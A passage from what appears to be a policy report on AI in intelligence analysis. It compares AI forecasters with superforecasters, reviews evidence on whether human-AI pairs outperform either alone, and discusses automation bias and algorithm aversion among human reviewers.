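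Dear's evidence for that step was thin. He pointed to automated stories in local newspapers and to the language model that OpenAI had recently held back as too dangerous to release. These examples showed that machines could write, but not that they could judge a threat better than an intelligence officer. He also cited research on predicting violent tendencies and political activism from personal data. Because attackers are so rare, that research is a much weaker basis for finding them than he implied.

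Requiring explicit assumptions is useful even if machines never judge better than people, because it lets a junior officer question a plan without questioning the commander's genius. But this requirement is hard to reconcile with Dear's expectation that machines will give correct advice that is difficult to explain. People can check such advice only by the machine's track record, so his argument depends on how good that record is.

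### How AI forecasters compare with superforecasters

Meehl's findings do not show how good language models are. Grove and Meehl defined mechanical prediction as any procedure that gives precisely reproducible results. A language model is in some respects more like a clinician than a formula, because it reads unstructured text, weighs it in a way nobody has written down, and may give a different answer the next time.

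Most of the best AI forecasters are purpose-built systems rather than off-the-shelf chatbots. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and keeps only recent and relevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster, estimated that an AI could do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He has since changed his mind, but he also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

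The current dispute began in July 2026 with Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. The Forecasting Research Institute answered that month with results from ForecastBench, a test it runs. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

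Half of the questions on ForecastBench are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about unusual events.

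The AI systems and the human forecasters answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the data, explains how they are compared. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, while AI systems have answered newer questions in many rounds since. To adjust for difficulty, the scoring subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220. Lower is better, but the uncertainty around both adjusted scores is several times larger than the difference between them.

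"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. One side could still be somewhat better. For Cassi, the test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large by chance about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute itself describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

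Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct test. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same questions over the same months. Metaculus compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

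| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 times in 100, though this does not prove that they are equal. The spring data were compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. But bots that lost badly in the middle of 2025 were competitive within a year.

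The best individual forecasters were still human in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots also varied widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an agency that bought an average system would get much worse forecasts than the best bots produced. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. An agency that can use only models on its own secure machines may be further behind.

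AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, because they are not strict head-to-head contests. The rankings can also mislead. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot built on a general Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

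The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Until they appear, the Metaculus tournament is the better evidence because its human forecasts are current.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The people who made those forecasts also worked largely alone and barely updated them, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in.

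The institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The point about teamwork is also fair, since matching these individuals does not show that AI can match the service Good Judgment sells. But the Metaculus professionals were current and their forecasts were counted as a team's, and the bots nearly matched them too. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". That fits the tournaments of early 2025, but neither of the 2026 tournaments.

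Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. Some market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Such questions reward access to data more than insight into a government's intentions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster adds that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually pass by luck. That doubt is reasonable when a single system passes, but less so when systems from several companies reach about the same level.

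Another possibility is that the models copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the answers from GPT-4.5, now an old model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that most systems would have done better by copying, since 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. His test is somewhat harsh, because it used a market price ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. But about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also did no better than a forecaster who repeated the older price.

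Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat the market. Each result was significant when Dominus tested it alone, but neither remained significant after a correction for running 527 tests. Like Cassi's system, the superforecasters had seen the market's prices, and one wrote that its 36 per cent looked "about right". If relying on prices weakens the system's result, it must also weaken the superforecasters' result to some extent.

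Good Judgment's best outside evidence is a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better. They gave the September 2025 cut a 100 per cent chance beforehand, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. But all three expected the cut, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test is too small to show a general human advantage.

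### What carries over to intelligence work

The tests suggest that an agency should take AI forecasts of public events seriously, particularly because a machine can answer questions that aren't worth a week of an expert's time. But the tests cover only part of what analysts do. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements from the Canadian reports, of which about 60 per cent were plain forecasts, 15 per cent were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and 25 per cent explained something that had already happened or was under way. Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournament scores explanations.

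Sources are the most obvious difference. The AI systems in these tests search the public web, often with a market price to guide them, but a question about a secret weapons programme has no public market. On ForecastBench, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 out of 100 on market questions when they weren't given the price, compared with 50 for always answering "50 per cent". With the price, they scored 68.1. The leading systems do their own research and may depend much less on prices, but nobody has shown how well they would forecast without them.

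An adversary may plant documents or feed an informant a false story to mislead an agency, whereas election results and temperature records rarely come from someone trying to deceive the forecaster. Deception fools people too, and the evidence does not show whether analysts handle it better than AI systems do. An agency could test this by giving analysts and an AI system the same old secret files, including some known deceptions, and comparing their forecasts. It would have to leave out cases whose outcomes the AI could have learned in training.

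Test questions also come ready-made, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, whereas an analyst may first have to notice what is worth asking. Good Judgment calls this the "upstream work" of forecasting and says the benchmark leaves it out. Writing precise questions is difficult even for professionals. In the Canadian study, outsiders could not clearly determine the outcome of about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague. AI might be good at this work, since it can generate and monitor thousands of questions cheaply, but a high score on other people's questions does not show that it is.

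Ministers often need conditional forecasts, such as whether a government would fall if its allies cut off aid. Many of these forecasts can't be scored because the condition never comes true. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters.

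A conditional forecast can also be accurate without telling a minister what a policy would cause. For example, countries that lose aid may be more likely to collapse because donors abandon governments that are already failing. To study causes, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one thing and see what follows. The method is clever, but governments and armies differ from the players of a game in ways that may matter a great deal.

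Average scores can hide skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose an agency forecasts 100 possible surprise attacks, of which one will happen. An analyst who always says zero gets a Brier score of 0.01. One who says 1 per cent for the 99 that never happen but 50 per cent for the real one scores about 0.003. The second analyst's warning is extremely valuable, but it improves the score by only about 0.007, which could easily disappear in an average over ordinary questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, according to Dominus, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain before the forecasters began.

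Some evidence suggests that both human and AI forecasters struggle with unprecedented change. Alexander notes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, within the year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. An agency that must warn about a new kind of weapon would want to know whether forecasters also underestimate change in fields other than AI.

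De Neufville argues that, besides a probability, decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. He expects AI to help, because it can answer follow-up questions immediately, while convening a panel of people is slow and expensive. But the tests score only the probability, so they do not show whether the explanation is sound. An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy may have to act on that explanation, for example by watching for the one development that would change the forecast.

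### Why success with events does not show success with individuals

A good record on coups and elections is not evidence that a system can identify future attackers. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million people will carry out an attack. A system that gave each person a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.00001, thousands of times lower than the Canadian analysts' score. But it would be useless for identifying attackers, because it would give them the same probability as everyone else.

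Forecasts of events can also draw on material that does not exist for most individuals. An election forecast can use polls, news coverage, market prices and the results of earlier elections. There is almost no such material about a man who has told nobody his plans, so a program that searches faster will find little more.

Meehl's evidence concerns individuals, including whether they commit violence or break parole. It supports using a formula when thousands of similar people have known outcomes, as with gun violence in Chicago. The AI tournaments show that machines can forecast adequately without a large set of identical past cases, as long as there is plenty of public information about the question. For terrorist attacks by individuals, there are usually neither enough similar cases nor enough public information.

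Assessing existing suspects, whose files can run to hundreds of pages, is the one task where newer AI might plausibly make a difference. A language model can read a whole file, including odd facts that no formula has a variable for. It might therefore notice some facts that should override a formula's prediction but that an overworked assessor would miss. Agencies could test this on old cases by giving assessors and a model the same files as they stood before the outcome was known. Because there are so few attackers, even a careful test would probably leave it very uncertain whether the model or the assessors judged better.

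## Does a human working with AI do better than either alone?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. An improvement over people working without AI therefore doesn't show that the pair beats the AI alone. If an agency's analysts forecast more accurately after it buys an AI system, the system has helped them, but its own forecasts might have been even more accurate without their changes. Researchers use the word synergy for the stricter result, in which the pair does better than either would alone.

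### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents search for new experiments, extract the numbers and update the analysis on a schedule. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

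*g* = *J* × (first average − second average) / standard deviation

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, people with AI average 65.3, and the standard deviation is 10 points. In a large sample, *g* would be 0.53.

The researchers found that people using AI scored higher on average than people working alone, by 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. The true gain may be somewhat lower, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

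Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, could be used to test for synergy, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. In these experiments, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results moved *g* to −0.20, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The better of the two alone is a demanding baseline for a human working with AI. An agency that has never tested its analysts and its software on the same questions does not know which is better, so it cannot simply choose the better one. Picking the higher of two measured averages also slightly overstates the baseline, because luck partly decides which is higher. But an agency that has run the test and found the software clearly better should expect to lose accuracy by adding a person in the usual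 way.

The AI agents may also have made mistakes in compiling the results. A model from a different company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked equally small samples themselves and call for larger independent audits.

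The new analysis updates the same team's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each tested the human, the AI and the pair. Its averages were similar to the new ones, at 0.64 against the human alone and −0.23 against the better of the two. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of those experiments predate today's leading language models and many used simple classifiers. Old technology is a less convincing explanation for the lack of synergy than it was in 2024, because the pattern has reappeared with generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies.

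Neither average is a good guide to how a particular tool will perform. In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so some pairs did far better or far worse than average.

### Who is stronger to begin with

The 2024 analysis explains part of this variation. The pair did better than either the human or the AI working alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

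One experiment shows the reversal especially clearly because the researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and identified birds in photographs in another.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

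On the review task, people working with AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A study that left out the AI's accuracy alone would have reported a great success. On the bird task, people working with AI were 9 points more accurate than people alone and 17 points more accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, so the results depended heavily on that skill. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This hypothesis fits both rows of the table.

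On yes-or-no questions, overruling an AI improves accuracy only if the analyst is right more than half of the times they do it. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 such questions and gets 850 right. An analyst overrules it 120 times, correcting 50 errors but spoiling 70 correct answers. The analyst has caught a third of the AI's mistakes, which looks impressive in a list of examples, but the pair gets only 830 right, 20 fewer than the AI alone.

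Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this idea into formal conditions for synergy, which depend on how well the human and the AI correct each other's errors. Meehl's broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, are examples of such corrections. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also observed what they call a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI because it is much stronger than they are. Synergy could still occur despite some automation bias if the human and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

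A human and an AI who make the same mistakes can do little to correct each other. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that when the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold, no rule for pooling answers and confidence ratings can beat the better partner. The idea is sound, but their simple formula for the threshold is exact only for partners who do little better than chance, so an agency could not safely apply it to skilled analysts. The argument also doesn't cover discussion, in which an analyst and an AI might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

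### Why a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one

A forecaster can compromise between two conflicting estimates, whereas the dental school in Grove and Meehl's example had to admit or reject an applicant. If one source puts the chance of a coup at 70 per cent and another puts it at 50, an agency can report 65.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when this kind of compromise helps. Let *p* be the existing forecast, *q* the second forecast and *y* the outcome, again coded 1 or 0. The existing forecast's error is *e* = *p* − *y*, and the disagreement between the forecasts is *d* = *q* − *p*. A combined forecast that gives the second source a weight of *w* is:

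*p* + *wd*

Its error is *e* + *wd*. The Brier score is the average squared error, so expanding the square gives:

average of (*e* + *wd*)² = average of *e*² + 2*wM* + *w*²*A*

Here *M* is the average of *d* × *e*, and *A* is the average of *d*². The first term is the existing forecast's own Brier score. The other two show what changes when the second source gets some weight. Setting the derivative with respect to *w*, which is 2*M* + 2*wA*, to zero gives the best weight and the resulting improvement:

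best *w* = −*M* / *A*

improvement = *M*² / *A*

The important thing about *M* is its sign. If the existing forecast is too high and the second is lower, *e* is positive and *d* is negative, so their product is negative. A negative *M* therefore means the second source tends to differ from the existing forecast in the right direction, even if it often overshoots by a lot.

Suppose that *A* is 0.04 and *M* is −0.01. Replacing the existing forecast with the second one means setting *w* to 1, which raises the Brier score by 2 × (−0.01) + 0.04 = 0.02, so the second forecast is worse alone. But the best weight is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, which lowers the score by 0.0001 / 0.04 = 0.0025. If the existing forecast scored 0.100, the second would score 0.120 and the combination 0.0975.

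The weight has to be about right. In this example, any weight between 0 and 0.5 helps, but a plain average, with a weight of exactly 0.5, gains nothing. An official who averages an analyst's forecast with a machine's may therefore get no benefit from a useful second opinion.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They statistically corrected these forecasts for past biases and added forecasts from four language models that could not search for news. The best language model's Brier score was 24.94 per cent worse than that of the corrected forecasts. But a combination of all the sources, weighted by their past results, beat the corrected forecasts by 3.35 per cent, scoring 0.0732 compared with 0.0757.

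The models helped least where many people had already forecast. Together they received an average weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A busy market may already reflect most of the information in a language model, although the study cannot prove that this is the reason. The result suggests that adding a model's forecast would help an agency more on an obscure question that one analyst covers than on an election that thousands of people are watching.

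These results are promising but not settled. In a later test on 1,173 new questions, the gain was nearly as large, at 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened. The researchers used only questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended, but they could not completely rule out that a model had learned some answers.

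The models were much weaker than the AI forecasters that roughly matched the best humans in 2026. But the same algebra applies if a machine becomes the better forecaster. An analyst who is less accurate overall can still improve the machine's forecasts, provided that the analyst tends to disagree with it in the right direction.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded a large test of human-machine forecasting called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Its second trial ran from April to November 2019. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) describe SAGE, the system they entered, in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*. SAGE was one of three competing systems, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020).

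The trial involved 1,085 people and 398 questions on subjects such as election results, battle deaths, disease and the price of petrol in Nairobi. A control group of 538 people forecast without help from a machine. SAGE's 547 participants were randomly assigned to three versions of its website. One showed charts of past data where available, another added a statistical model's forecast, and the third also let people adjust the model.

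SAGE's best method scored 0.3065, about 10 per cent better than the 0.3398 scored by the best method based on the control group alone, but little of the improvement came from the machines. These Brier scores add up the errors for every possible answer and run from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with the scores given earlier.

Applying SAGE's pooling method to the control group's forecasts produced about 31 per cent of the improvement. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants brought the total to 97 per cent, and adding the models' forecasts supplied only the last 3 per cent. SAGE's best method pooled both groups and so drew on twice as many people as the control method, which means some of its advantage may simply have come from the larger crowd. The models may have contributed slightly more than 3 per cent, because about two-thirds of SAGE's participants had access to model forecasts,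 which could have influenced their own.

The average participant who saw a model's forecast did no better than the average participant in the control group. Skilled forecasters did benefit, especially on questions with charts. As in the bird experiment, people who were already good made better use of the machine. The version with adjustable models was meant to make people more willing to use the models, but participants rarely adjusted them.

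SAGE's models were mostly simple methods that extended a trend in past data, and they could help little with questions such as whether a leader would resign. A current AI forecaster can read the news about that leader, so the tiny contribution of SAGE's models is weak evidence of how much AI could add now. The finding that good pooling helps probably applies better to current AI, because it does not depend on the models.

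### The hybrid confirmation tree

A much simpler method needs no formula for weights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose this rule for yes-or-no questions:

1. A person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

In the hotline case, an analyst and an AI system would separately decide whether to open an investigation, and a second analyst would look at the case only if they disagreed. Every final decision would therefore have the support of at least one person.

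If each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right. The table applies the formula to people who are right 70 per cent of the time. Three such people taking a majority vote would be right 78.4 per cent of the time.

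| Machine's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree beats the three-person vote? | Tree beats the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | No | Yes |
| 80% | 82.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 86.8% | Yes | No |

The tree beats both only when the machine is somewhat better than the people. With people this accurate, the tree is less accurate than the machine once the machine is right more than about 84 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent accurate machine, the tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for the vote if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

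Berger and colleagues tested the rule on existing data about skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical events. On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28 per cent fewer human answers. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, with a language model from 2024, it was 4.5 points more accurate.

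The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The errors were not independent, and the conditions the tree needed to beat both people alone and the machine alone never occurred in the data. If accuracy on these questions were all that mattered, the best policy would have been to use the machine alone. The case for the tree is that an organisation that insists on human approval can get it with fewer staff and fewer errors than a human vote.

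The tree also lets an agency choose which mistakes to risk, by setting the threshold at which the machine's probability counts as a yes. At a threshold of 0, the machine's answer is always yes, so only one person needs to say yes. At a threshold of 1, its answer is almost always no, so both people must say yes. An agency could use a low threshold for reading a file and a high one for starting surveillance.

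In these tests, the researchers used the tree to combine answers that people had already given, so the second person never knew there was a tie to break. An analyst who learns that a colleague and a machine disagree may examine the case more carefully, or may guess which answer came from the machine and favour or distrust it.

### How to combine an analyst and a machine

Most of this evidence favours collecting the two judgements separately. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the existing forecast first, the models became more accurate, with their Brier score falling from 0.102 to 0.098. But the models' forecasts also moved closer to it, and the value of combining the two fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models were probably repeating much of what the existing forecast contained.

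The same could happen to an analyst who reads the machine's forecast before making their own. If only the analyst's forecast will reach the minister, seeing the machine's first may well improve it. If someone will combine the two, the analyst should write down a probability before looking at the machine's. This takes time, and a person or program has to combine the forecasts afterwards.

When human and AI forecasts are combined, each source should be weighted by its record rather than its stated confidence. In the language-model study, past results gave some indication of when a model would beat the existing forecast, but the models' stated confidence predicted this no better than chance. SAGE gave more weight to people who had forecast well before. By the end of the competition, its best method gave a model's forecast as much weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with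 a series of past data, and four on other questions.

Setting such weights requires many questions with known outcomes. Even with 398 questions, SAGE's team had too few results in the first months to tell which models were good. Agencies that do not record how their forecasts turn out cannot set weights, and attacks by individuals are too rare to provide enough outcomes.

Human effort is most valuable where the person has information the machine lacks. SAGE's website applied part of this idea by hiding questions that already had plenty of forecasts and steering people towards neglected ones. In an agency, a program could forecast exchange rates and oil output, while an analyst judges whether an informant they have dealt with for years is lying. The outreach workers in Chicago's READI trial had this kind of knowledge.

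The 2026 meta-analysis found that pairs came closer to synergy when the human and the AI did different parts of the task than when both did all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison was exploratory, and that experiments which divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain in those three could easily have been due to chance.

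### How close the experiments come to analysts' work

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition had the subject matter closest to intelligence analysis, but its participants were not analysts. Benjamin's team recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $20 a week for at least five forecasts. The people in the ForecastBench data were also members of the public. Analysts may have more knowledge to draw on when correcting a machine. In the 2026 meta-analysis, such online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results based on them may understate what professionals would gain.

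The tasks were also tidier than an analyst's, with ready-made questions and no planted evidence. About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, those working with AI did slightly better on average than either alone, but there were only 34 such results and the gain was not statistically significant. An analyst does both kinds of work, such as choosing between "likely" and "very likely" and working out a new explanation.

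Averages can also hide the most serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very harmful errors. Suppose an analyst makes 20 of a machine's routine forecasts worse but notices that a report of an imminent attack rests on a forged document. Most agencies would accept that trade-off. But to rely on analysts for this, an agency would need evidence that they catch such errors more often than they introduce them, and most experiments are too small to include many errors of this kind.

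An agency could learn more from its own work by scoring analysts alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same questions. Only about one in eight of the experiments in the 2026 analysis scored all three. The analysts working alone would have to answer before seeing the AI's output, which becomes harder to arrange once everyone has the software.

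## Do human reviewers really check what the machine flags?

In experiments, people reject most of a machine's wrong advice, but an agency cannot assume that its analysts will do the same at work. Analysts may have only seconds to check each flag, little practice at finding errors, and good reason to fear blame if they wrongly overrule the system. A system bought to support their judgement can then make most of the decisions, although the rules still assign those decisions to analysts.

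### How support turns into replacement

The simplest cause is lack of time. If *N* analysts each have *H* hours a day for review and the system raises *F* flags, the average time for each flag is:

minutes per flag = 60*NH* / *F*

Suppose ten analysts each review flags for six hours a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Together they can check 240 flags a day. If the agency then connects new data sources or lowers the alert threshold without hiring more analysts, they can still check only 240.

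| Flags per day | Time for each flag | Share that could get a 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| 1,200 | 3 minutes | 20% |
| 3,600 | 1 minute | 7% |
| 10,800 | 20 seconds | 2% |

If analysts spent 15 minutes on each flag, they would leave 960 of the 1,200 daily flags unread. After five days the backlog would amount to 20 days' work. The obvious way to avoid this is to shorten each check, which requires no policy change because an analyst still approves every flag.

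A machine that is usually right adds to the problem. If 90 per cent of flags are correct, an analyst who checks each one fully finds a mistake about every two and a half hours. At 99 per cent, finding one takes about 25 hours, or four days of review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can therefore make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, even if the agency makes fewer mistakes overall.

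Analysts also have to think about blame. If an analyst in the hotline case closes the file on the man who scored 0.81 and the man then attacks, an inquiry would find the score and the name of the analyst who overruled it. If the analyst keeps a harmless pool cleaner under surveillance, probably nobody will find out. Blame can also discourage action. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which might make an officer hesitate to approve a strike.

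Military accidents show how habit can add to a machine's errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, both involving the Patriot, an air-defence missile system. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, but the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

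### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

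In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from the AI. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

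This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the main measure shows, because people are right to switch when the advice is correct. A separate analysis of accuracy gives it some support. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured automation bias more directly, using easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets adopted the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group.

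The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference in automation bias, but they did not assign anyone to be trained. West Point also selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets got 77 per cent correct during practice, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this gap in performance.

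Both experiments probably understate the problem for a busy agency. Participants saw ten aircraft, not hundreds, and nobody would blame them for overruling the AI. The AI was also wrong too often for participants to become complacent. The experiments didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. These may be the more dangerous kind of error for an analyst who sees only flagged material.

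Professionals who use language models make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those who received only sound advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so such training does not fully protect people from bad advice.

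### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct machine output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

One experiment seems to show that aversion to AI advice is far more common than automation bias. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent. For the public, the figures were 45.1 and 9.0 per cent.

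These figures are doubtful evidence of aversion. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about 45 per cent of all rounds included AI advice, so roughly 1,580 easy rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch, and to count them as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

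Aversion is still a risk for agencies. The meta-analyses of human-AI pairs found that when an AI is more accurate than the person working with it, the pair tends to be less accurate than the AI alone. This can happen when people overrule the AI too often. An agency that only cautions its analysts against trusting machines may reduce automation bias but lead them to dismiss good warnings.

### Rare targets and lost skills

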